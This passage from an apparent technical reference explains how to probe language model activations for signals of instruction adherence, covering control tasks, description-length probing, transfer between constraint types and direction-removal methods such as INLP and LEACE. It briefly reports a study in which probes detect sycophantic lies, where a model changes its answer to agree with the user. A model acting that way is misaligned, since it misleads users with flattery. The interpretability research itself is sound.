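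Li and colleagues also found a weakness in control tasks. Control accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. The multilayer probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained GPT-2 to 45.7% on the random one, evidently because trained activations make word identity easier to read. Probes can even rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of baseline. The team's own method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 output the tag itself, was the least selective on the control task but learned the least from random weights, at 13.1%. Reporting only one of these baselines is therefore an incomplete check.

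### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that a probe's final accuracy does not show how hard it was to reach. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, and wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. The better the activations predict the labels, the fewer bits she needs to send.

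In their online version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. With K possible labels and S − 1 trained probes, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), for i = 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next.

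Suppose there are 1,000 adherence labels, half 1 and half 0. Without compression, each label takes one bit to encode. If a probe trained on the first 100 labels assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of every later label, each of those takes 0.152 bits, and the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 237 bits. If the probe predicts at chance until it has been trained on 800 labels, the total is 800 + 200 × 0.152 ≈ 830 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the adherence signal is much easier to extract in the first case.

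Voita and Titov applied this to the control task for parts of speech. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96. A second version of the method, which directly includes the probe's weights in the length, gave similar results. It also removed units that the probe did not need, leaving 55 and 35 in the two hidden layers for real tags and 272 and 260 for random ones.

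Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the model with random weights above the word vectors, while the online description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

### Should the probe be simple?

These methods all assume that it matters how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disputed the usual preference for simple probes. They define the purpose of probing as estimating the mutual information I(y; h), the amount by which an activation h reduces uncertainty about a label y. A probe's expected loss on new data is

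loss = H(y) − I(y; h) + D,

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label without the activation, and D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, so H(y) − loss is never more than the true information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. On this view, to ask whether the activations encode a property or the probe has learned the task is to pose a false choice. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a measure should penalise memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

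Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, if every different input produces different activations, the activations together contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Anyone who has the fox prompt and the finished response can check whether the response is valid JSON, so activations that preserve the text must also contain the answer. Mutual information then describes the text and doesn't show what the model has worked out. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a legitimate alternative goal, but say that it needs a rigorous definition.

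Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction with the same equation. The loss can be lower because the activations carry more information about the label (a larger I) or because the probe fits better (a smaller D). A difference in loss between layers or models may therefore come from the probe rather than the activations. A probe still needs information in the activations to succeed on new data, because if I is zero the expected loss cannot fall below H(y).

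Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with the control that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which degrades the activations instead of randomising the labels. In theory the two have nearly identical errors, but across more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlations between them were only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Correlations this low are weak evidence that the controls are interchangeable, although Zhu and Rudzicz describe the agreement as strong because other pairs of measures in the experiment correlated about as weakly.

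Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), who included some of the objectors, later took a middle position in *Pareto Probing*. They showed that strictly preferring simple probes also leads to absurd results. For parts of speech, this preference favours vectors that only identify each word over the activations of BERT, a trained language model. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes, and using harder tasks. They also point out that a description length depends on prior assumptions about which probes count as simple, although Voita and Titov found that their description lengths ranked real and control labels correctly in all ten probe settings they tried on ELMo's word vectors.

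Linear probes are a sensible starting point because one form of the shared-component hypothesis concerns a single direction, which is what a linear probe tests for. If the linear probe fails, a small multilayer probe with its own control can show whether the information is present in another form.

### Properties the model does not need

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. In the tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, probes recovered tense from encoders whose training task did not require it. The team ran two similar experiments, which held fixed the grammatical number of the subject or the object. For example, they kept only training pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject, so that number could not help in judging whether one sentence follows from the other. They compared these encoders with others trained on equally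 many ordinary pairs, in which number varied.

Probes recovered subject number with 76% to 80% accuracy from the restricted encoders and 77% to 82% from the ordinary ones. For object number, the ranges were 72% to 75% and 73% to 76%. The probes could not have relied on memorised vocabulary, because the words that carried the property in the test set did not appear in their training data. When training started from random word vectors, accuracy on ordinary data fell to between 67% and 70% for subjects and between 61% and 65% for objects, still above the 50% expected from guessing. With synthetic data, probes recovered a property from the encoders with accuracy well above chance, even when the property was random noise with respect to the encoders' task.

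An adherence signal that passes a control task could therefore still be a by-product of predicting text.

### Baselines built from the prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions shows how much a probe's score can depend on the prompt. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as responding in JSON and responding in plain English. They put each constraint in the system prompt in turn, phrased it in five ways, and combined these variations with 50 requests. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. For probing, they discarded examples of the more common outcome until both outcomes were equally frequent.

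The corrected probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at layer 26, on the last token before the response. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 0.495, as expected for guessing. A more demanding baseline was a logistic classifier that had no access to the model and used only which of the 41 conflicts the prompt contained, how each side was phrased, and which constraint was in the system prompt. This classifier reached 0.800, so the activations added about 17 percentage points.

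Those 17 points may overstate what the model's own processing contributes. Suppose that Llama always writes plain English when English and JSON conflict, whether or not the system prompt is what requests English. Llama then follows the system prompt exactly when it requests English. The baseline can't represent this rule because it has only one weight for this conflict and one weight, shared across all 41 conflicts, for the order of the constraints. A probe can represent the rule if the activations encode which constraint is in the system prompt. A stricter baseline would estimate a separate success rate for every combination of conflict and order.

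The transfer results are also a reason to be cautious about concluding that there is a general signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, corrected probes averaged 0.68 when training and test conflicts came from the same category of constraint, and 0.50 across categories. On gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. The within-category scores are far below the pooled peaks of 0.951 and 0.930, perhaps because pooled probes benefit from differences between conflicts. Smaller training sets could also have lowered the within-category scores.

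The pooled peaks for these two models also occur at different tokens, the last generated token for Qwen and the first for gpt-oss. The team compares them with prompt-only baselines of 0.750 and 0.770. But Qwen has already written the response by its last token, so the probe may simply be detecting JSON. The appropriate baseline at that position is a classifier trained on the response text.

### Choosing among layers and positions

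Researchers usually train a probe at every layer, often at several token positions, and report the best score. If they pick the best probe with the same examples they use to measure its accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high.

Suppose a researcher tests probes from 32 layers on the same 100 examples, half of them compliant, and no layer contains any relevant information. Each score averages 50%, with a standard deviation of

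√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 60%. With ten token positions there are 320 probes, and the best would average more than 64%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so real scores are not independent and the inflation is smaller, but a search over uninformative probes will still tend to produce a winner above 50%.

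The problem shrinks as the test set grows. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained logistic regression on 5,000 examples with cross-validation, so each example was used to test a probe that had not trained on it. If the corrected probe's 0.97 was measured on a similar number of examples, its sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point, and choosing the best layer can't explain much of the 17-point gap.

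The random seed, like a small sample, can add noise to a probe's accuracy. When Voita and Titov repeated their part-of-speech experiment with different seeds, ELMo's first contextual layer scored higher than the second with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%). A difference in accuracy between layers must be larger than this variation to support a claim that adherence is "best represented" at one of them.

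To prevent the inflation, researchers can split the data into three parts. They train every probe on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose the layer, position and penalty λ, and measure the chosen probe's accuracy once on the third (the test set). For each estimate, for example, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on the test set. Hewitt and Liang reported accuracies on the same data they used to decide when to stop training, so Voita and Titov used separate test data when they repeated the experiments.

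All the responses to a prompt should also stay in the same part here. When there is too little data for three parts, the researcher can repeat the whole search many times with shuffled labels and compare the highest accuracy from the real search with the highest accuracy from each shuffled search, since each search has the same number of chances to produce a high accuracy by luck.

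## Comparing general probes, specialist probes and transfer

When a specialist probe passes the accuracy checks, the activations contain an adherence signal for one constraint type. To find out whether several types share a signal, researchers compare probes trained on different sets of types. They do this in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions on the same data.

### Three tests of sharing

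In the simplest test, the researcher trains one specialist probe per constraint type and one general probe on the pooled data, then compares them on held-out examples of each type. If every type used the same signal and nothing else, the general probe should match the specialists.

The second test applies each specialist to every other constraint type. With nine types, the results form a 9 × 9 matrix. The diagonal shows how each specialist performs on its own type, and the other 72 cells measure transfer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* summarises a matrix for 25 reasoning tasks by averaging separately over pairs that need the same kind of reasoning and pairs that need different kinds. A study of instruction following could likewise compare transfer between two counting constraints with transfer from counting to tone.

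To interpret how well a probe transfers to a task, we need the score of a specialist trained on that task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A probe trained on statements that count over two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that count over five cities (0.5 is chance). A specialist trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so a linear signal was present and the first probe missed it. If the specialist had also scored 0.57, there would have been little linear signal for the first probe to find.

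In the third test, the researcher trains a general probe on all constraint types except one, tests it on the missing type, and repeats this for each type. Neuroscientists use a similar measure called cross-condition generalization performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts it with ordinary cross-validation, in which the training data include some trials from every condition, so the decoder only has to generalize to new trials. The choice of conditions to leave out can affect the score, so *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* averages over 36 ways of splitting the conditions.

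### A model with nine constraint types

A simple model shows what each test can detect. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a description of measured data. Let the activation for a response to a constraint of type k be

h = y(a·s + b·t_k) + noise,

where y is +1 if the response complies and −1 if it fails, and the two outcomes are equally common. The direction s is shared by all types, and t_k belongs to type k alone. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and there are K = 9 types.

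A linear probe with weights w predicts compliance when w · h is positive. On type k, this score averages w · (a·s + b·t_k) for compliant responses and the negative of that for failures. Its standard deviation is the length of w, written ‖w‖. The probe's accuracy is therefore

Φ(w · (a·s + b·t_k) / ‖w‖),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With plenty of data, the difference-in-means method gives the following weights, up to a factor of two that does not affect accuracy:

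| Test | Weights w | Average score on compliant responses of type k | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | a·s + b·t_k | a² + b² | Φ(√(a² + b²)) |
| General probe | a·s + (b/K)(sum of all t) | a² + b²/K | Φ(√(a² + b²/K)) |
| Transfer from type j to type k | a·s + b·t_j | a² | Φ(a²/√(a² + b²)) |
| General probe with type k left out | a·s + (b/(K−1))(sum of the other t) | a² | Φ(a²/√(a² + b²/(K−1))) |

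The general probe's squared length, for example, is a² + b²/K, where b²/K is the sum of K terms of (b/K)². In the last two rows, the average score does not include b because the probe was not trained on any examples along t_k.

Four choices of a and b give these accuracies:

| Strength of the signals | Specialist | General | Pairwise transfer | Left-out type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared only (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
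| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Separate only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong separate only (a = 0, b = 3) | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the shared component is as strong as the separate ones (a = b = 1), the specialists still beat the general probe by about 7 points. This is because each specialist can use its own type's direction at full strength, while the general probe has to spread its weight over nine such directions. A general probe that does worse than specialists is therefore weak evidence against a shared component.

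A general probe that beats chance is equally weak evidence for a shared mechanism. With no shared direction (a = 0), the probe can still combine nine unrelated directions to reach 0.63 at b = 1 and 0.84 at b = 3. It also reaches 0.84 when the shared direction is the only signal. The left-out test distinguishes these cases, giving 0.84 when all of the signal is shared and 0.50 when none of it is.

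Heo and colleagues describe a single instruction-following dimension, while Rocchetti and Ferrara argue against a universal mechanism, partly because their general probes did worse than specialist probes and transfer was weak. The general probes' worse performance is consistent with either view.

Pairwise transfer also responds to a shared component, but less strongly, because each specialist probe mixes the shared direction with its own. When the shared signal is half as strong as the separate ones (a = 0.5, b = 1), pairwise transfer is only 0.59, which could be mistaken for noise in a small test set. The left-out probe scores 0.66, close to the 0.69 that a probe along s alone would reach. Training on more types further reduces the weight of the separate directions. For a = b = 1, accuracy on a new type rises from 0.76 with one training type to 0.79 with two, 0.83 with eight and just under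 0.84 with forty. If a is zero, accuracy stays at 0.50 however many types are used. A rising curve would therefore be better evidence for a shared component than any one score.

Researchers can also check whether the model fits their data. Specialist and general accuracies of 0.92 and 0.85 imply a = b = 1, and the model then predicts accuracies of 0.76 for pairwise transfer and 0.83 for a left-out type. If the observed transfer is very different, the directions must be arranged in some other way. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* makes a similar comparison for neural recordings and reports that decoders transfer much as its own model of the neural code predicts.

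### Related types, unequal signals and limited data

Some real constraint types are probably more closely related than others. Suppose the nine types fall into three families of three, such as counts, formats and tones. Each family has its own direction with strength 1, and no direction is common to all nine. If the researcher leaves out one counting constraint, the training data still include the other two, and the left-out probe's accuracy is Φ(2/√22) ≈ 0.67 even though the families share nothing. Leaving out the whole family lowers it to 0.50. The left-out test can therefore support a claim about instructions in general only if the training data also exclude close relatives of the test type.

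The matrix can also be asymmetric when the shared component is equally strong everywhere. Suppose a = 1 for both JSON and tone, but b is 3 for JSON, whose brackets are easy to detect, and 1 for tone. A probe trained on JSON puts most of its weight on JSON's own direction and scores Φ(1/√10) ≈ 0.62 on tone, while the tone probe scores 0.76 on JSON. So an asymmetric matrix doesn't by itself show that one skill depends on another. The constraint types that are easiest to detect may also be the worst to train on for transfer.

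The size of the training set can even reverse the order of general and specialist probes. With n training examples and d dimensions, the estimated difference in means contains a random error whose squared length is about d/n, on the scale of the weights in the first table. Take d = 4,096, a = b = 1 and 1,000 examples per type. A specialist then scores about

Φ(2/√(2 + 4.1)) ≈ 0.79,

while the general probe, with 9,000 examples, scores about

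Φ(1.11/√(1.11 + 0.46)) ≈ 0.81.

The general probe is more accurate only because it has nine times as much training data. This advantage is smaller in practice because real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, but a fair comparison still requires plotting both probes' accuracies against the number of training examples.

### Shifted thresholds and AUROC

The model assumes that zero is the right threshold for every type. But activations for JSON responses differ from those for formal prose in many ways that have nothing to do with adherence, and some of these differences may raise or lower all of a probe's scores. If the probe's accuracy would be Φ(z) with the right threshold, and the new type shifts every score by δ standard deviations, the accuracy becomes

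½Φ(z + δ) + ½Φ(z − δ).

For the left-out probe with a = b = 1, a shift of two standard deviations lowers accuracy from 0.83 to 0.57. Compliant responses still tend to score higher than failures, but nearly all responses of both kinds fall on the same side of the threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this problem. The curve plots the share of compliant responses that a probe accepts against the share of failures it accepts, as the threshold varies. The area equals the share of pairs of one compliant and one failing response in which the probe scores the compliant one higher, with ties counted as half. For example, suppose a probe scores two failures at 2.1 and 2.4 and two compliant responses at 3.0 and 3.5. With a threshold of zero, it accepts all four and is right half the time, but its AUROC is 1 because both compliant responses score higher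 than both failures.

AUROC and accuracy are on different scales. In the nine-type model, an accuracy of Φ(z) corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(√2·z), so the left-out probe's accuracy of 0.83 becomes an AUROC of 0.91, and the pairwise 0.76 becomes 0.84. The researcher should also compute AUROC separately for each constraint type. Pooling the types would compare many compliant responses of one type with failures of another, so a shift between types would distort the result again.

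In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) show how large the threshold problem can be. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Activations from most datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. When they trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, the default threshold classified 34% of wrong answers as correct on average, and about 69% or more in a fifth of cases.

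They tried to fix this with conformal prediction, which uses calibration examples to set a threshold that limits the error rate, here to 30%. The standard version reduced the average error rate to 25%. A multi-task version reduced it to 9%, but accepted only 24% of correct answers, down from 52%. If a few labelled examples of the new type are available, recalibrating the threshold on them is more direct. If successes and failures are equally common in every type, subtracting each type's average activation also removes the shift and needs no labels from the new type.

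### What pooled probes show about truthfulness

Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions, while probes for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer to or from other datasets. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a specialist probe trained on that dataset, and a probe trained on all seven did slightly worse than the specialists. A shifted threshold can't explain the transfer results, because they were measured with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The team concluded that a model has many "geometries of truth", one for each kind of task.

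The poor pairwise transfer supports this conclusion, but some of the team's other arguments are weaker. They describe probe directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. In the nine-type model, the cosine similarity between two specialists is

a²/(a² + b²),

which is exactly 0.5 when the shared and separate signals are equally strong. A value of 0.2 would still leave a fifth of the squared signal in common.

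They also found that adding up the weights of the individual specialists gave a probe about as good as training on all the data, and took this as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal. But in the nine-type model, the sum of the specialists' weights is

K·a·s + b(t₁ + … + t_K),

which is K times the general probe's weights whatever the value of a. The result would be the same with a strong shared component. A further experiment fitted a probe for each dataset using only combinations of the other datasets' probes, and it too fell short of the specialist. The model predicts this shortfall, from 0.92 to 0.83, when a = b = 1. What counts against a shared component is a left-out score near chance, and a score below the specialist's is not enough.

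Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a more favourable conclusion about shared directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, and on several kinds of lying. Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth, but they were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each one, and the team concluded that general truth directions exist despite the poor transfer between some pairs of domains.

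That joint probe had training examples from every domain, so it corresponds to the general probe in the nine-type model, not to the left-out test. A joint probe can do well without a shared signal if each domain has a strong enough signal of its own. Ying and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that their general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones. Such a direction would still be general by their definition, which depends only on what a direction can decode. To show that the model has a common signal, they would need a joint probe that detects sycophantic lies without having been trained on any. According to the same paper, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised robustly to new tasks while single-dataset probes lost about 25% of their accuracy, the pattern a shared component would produce.

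Ying and colleagues also found a better predictor of transfer than ordinary cosine similarity. For probes with weights u and v and test data with covariance matrix S, they compute

uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu · vᵀSv).

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. Weighting by S discounts directions along which the activations barely vary, and there are many of these because the data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. However, the formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes is the test domain's own specialist, which was nearly perfect in this study, so another probe with similar scores will almost inevitably do well too. The measure therefore describes which probes agree, but is not independent evidence of why they agree.

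### Reversed signs and shared surface cues

Some probes do much worse than chance on a new type. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. An AUROC of 0 requires as much information as an AUROC of 1, so treating it as a simple failure to transfer would miss the relation between the two types.

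The same thing could easily happen with constraints. "I live in a tiny house" satisfies a prompt that requires the word "house" and violates one that forbids it. A probe trained on word inclusion may learn to detect the word itself, and would then classify responses to the exclusion prompt backwards. Averaging over a matrix hides such cases, because cells of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5. Researchers should therefore inspect each cell and test for departures from 0.5 in both directions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses a two-tailed permutation test, which compares each score with scores from shuffled labels. A decoder trained on whether a participant's own position was to the left or right scored 0.73 on the position of the prey they chose to pursue, and 0.32 on the position of the prey they didn't choose. Both scores were far from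 the shuffled results, and the study's interpretation of the 0.32 is that the same axis was inverted.

A reversed sign usually means the probe has found something other than adherence. Poulis and colleagues traced their reversal to a direction whose relation to truth flips when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a direction that works for statements with and without "not" explained about 10%. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, and the one that works for both kinds of statement dominated by the middle layers, where the probes began to transfer correctly.

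Surface cues can also produce transfer with the right sign, which is harder to detect. If failures tend to be longer than successes for all nine constraint types, the shared direction s in the model could represent response length. The left-out test would then succeed even if the language model had no common representation of adherence. Training on both inclusion and exclusion prompts would stop a probe from relying on the presence of a word, but not from relying on length.

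One control is to test a classifier given only the cue, such as response length, on the left-out type. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have not improved the prediction. Another control is to pair the same text with one prompt it satisfies and one it violates, as in the four-word and seven-word fox prompts. This removes cues that depend on the text alone.

Another control changes only the property of interest and measures how far the activation moves along the probe's direction. *CG-Probes* (2026) applies this to patients' queries, using pairs matched for topic. For two of the properties it studies, changing a property's grade moved activations 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as paraphrasing the query without changing the grade. The movement was in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases. In the same study, shuffling the labels across queries reduced the probes' performance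 to chance, but this control is less informative here because it also breaks the link between the labels and any surface cue.

Changing the vocabulary between training and test data can show that a probe doesn't depend on particular words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on questions about real things and tested it on a second benchmark whose questions use nonsense names. The probe scored between 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24, so it can't have depended on the real-world words. It could still have depended on sentence structures the two benchmarks share.

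### Layers, prompts and non-linear signals

That probe transferred at close to chance up to layer 16, so a researcher who tested only layer 12 would have concluded that the two benchmarks share nothing. Different properties also become detectable at different depths. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts were nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic performed best in much later layers. If JSON adherence is clearest at layer 5 and formality at layer 20, a general probe at any single layer is at a disadvantage against specialists that each use their own best layer.

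To separate this from a real lack of sharing, researchers can train and test probes at the same layer and report the full matrix for every layer. For a single score on a left-out type, they should choose the layer using validation data from the training types only, because choosing the layer that works best on the left-out type would leak information about that type into the test. The model may also represent the same property along different directions at different depths, which a comparison within each layer can miss.

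Prompt wording also affects transfer. In the same study, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements presented without an instruction. Adding an instruction to judge whether each statement was correct raised the average AUROC to 0.96. Comparisons between constraint types should use the same prompt template, because changing the template can make directions look unrelated.

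Finally, a shared signal may not be linear. Suppose activations have a value of +1 along a direction m for some constraint types and −1 for others, and compliance moves them forwards along a direction s for the first group and backwards for the second. A linear probe trained on one type works on that type, but its predictions are reversed on types from the other group. A general linear probe trained equally on both groups does no better than chance. A probe that multiplies the values along m and s would work for all types. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found some evidence of non-linear signals when predicting whether a model would answer correctly. With GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a multilayer probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. Under standard decoding, multilayer probes offered little or no improvement over linear ones.

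A natural control is to repeat the comparison with a small multilayer probe, but its pooled accuracy is even harder to interpret. If activations from different constraint types form clearly separate clusters, a multilayer probe can identify the type first and then apply that type's own direction. In the nine-type model with a = 0 and b = 1, this would raise the general probe's accuracy from 0.63 to the specialists' 0.84 even though the types share nothing. The multilayer probe therefore needs its own left-out test. Azizian and colleagues ran one with a mixture of 16 small networks and a gate that chose among them for each activation. On left-out datasets, the mixture did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data, even when they tuned its settings on the test dataset. This makes it less likely that all seven datasets share a simple non-linear signal, though six training datasets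 may be too few for a flexible probe to learn a rule that holds on a seventh.

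## Removing a direction and measuring what is lost

Direction removal, unlike a transfer test, changes the model's activations. A researcher deletes the signal that a probe detects and measures what gets worse. The result depends on how much of the signal the researcher deletes and on what else is deleted with it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe with weights w detects only the part of an activation that lies along w. Subtracting that part gives

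h′ = h − (u · h)u, with u = w/‖w‖.

Now w · h′ is zero for every activation, so the probe always makes the same prediction.

A probe for several classes has one row of weights per class, and the rows form a matrix W. The **row space** of W contains every direction that combinations of its rows can produce. The **null space** contains every activation h for which Wh = 0. Any activation is the sum of a row-space part, which the probe uses, and a null-space part, which it ignores. The projection

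P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

keeps only the null-space part. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. If W has only one row, Ph equals h′ above.

One projection often fails to remove a piece of information, because activations can hold it along several directions. *Refit the Probe* illustrates this with an activation (y, y) that stores a label twice. If a probe uses the first number, the projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. In the paper's experiments on small models, a probe retrained after one removal came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On a bracket-counting task, removing one direction lowered a model's own accuracy by almost a third, even though a new probe still found the information. On another task, it lowered a pretrained model's accuracy by only 0.02%.

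Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the projection until no linear classifier works, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

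Each new classifier is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the final projection keeps only the component that lies in every classifier's null space. For a binary label, n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small multilayer network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find.

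When *Refit the Probe* removed the full set of directions found by INLP instead of single directions, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing random sets of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The model that had lost 0.02% from removing a single direction lost almost all of its accuracy on the same task when the full set was removed.

A newly trained probe can still read a direction that has been weakened but not removed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks parts of an activation without setting them to zero. New probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering, because a probe can compensate for the shrinking with larger weights.

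### Removing less with LEACE

Each round of INLP deletes whole dimensions, along with anything else that varies along them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that much smaller changes are enough. It proved that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. This holds for the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression and for other convex losses.

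LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions that correlate with the label, and finally reverses the rescaling. For adherence labels, which have two values, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − d · [c · (h − μ)] / (c · d),

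where μ is the average activation, d is the difference in means between compliant responses and failures, and c is the covariance-corrected probe direction. LEACE estimates the signal along c, where it is clearest, and subtracts it along d.

The earlier example with two numbers shows the difference from INLP. Each activation was (s + n + e, n/10), where s was adherence, n was the formality of the text and e was noise. There, d was (2, 0) and c was proportional to (1, −10), so LEACE gives

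r(h) = (s + n + e, n/10) − (s + e, 0) = (n, n/10).

This removes adherence and leaves formality intact. With INLP, the first round removes the direction (1, −10), but a new probe still predicts adherence correctly about 63% of the time. The second round removes the only remaining dimension, and so removes formality too. If the model then wrote badly, a researcher couldn't tell whether the loss of adherence or the loss of formality was the cause.

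Belrose and colleagues found a similar contrast when removing information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly detectable, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

Mean projection is a simpler alternative that projects out the difference in means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reported in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

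*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other, as measured by AUROC, even when the two groups have equal averages. For example, if failures always score 0, while compliant responses score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

The averages may also be equal only across the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that removal could hide gender across a set of biographies but leave it detectable among the nurses. Similarly, removing adherence from data pooled across constraint types can leave it detectable within each type.

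### A worse probe or a worse model

After removing a direction, a researcher can test another probe on the edited activations, or put them back into the network and see what the model writes. Only the second test can show that the model uses the removed direction.

The two measurements can give different results. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe distinguished text that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised from text it had not. Removing the probe's direction at one layer reduced the gap between the two kinds of text from 0.643 to 0.161. But the model still reproduced the memorised passages, and its average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116. Later layers also rebuilt part of the signal.

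*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) measured the output instead. It removed a direction associated with derailed responses from every layer of a language model as the model wrote. In two repetitions, the number of derailed responses out of 50 fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses. The random removal changed the wording of most responses but barely changed how many derailed.

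### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned removal into a general test of what a model uses. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse. For each of six grammatical and semantic properties, the team ran INLP on BERT's final activations until a linear classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts the word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

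Deleting hundreds of dimensions harms a model whatever they contain. As a control, the team removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage, they concluded they had no evidence that BERT used the property. In a second control, they added the correct label for the removed property to each edited activation and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

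| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
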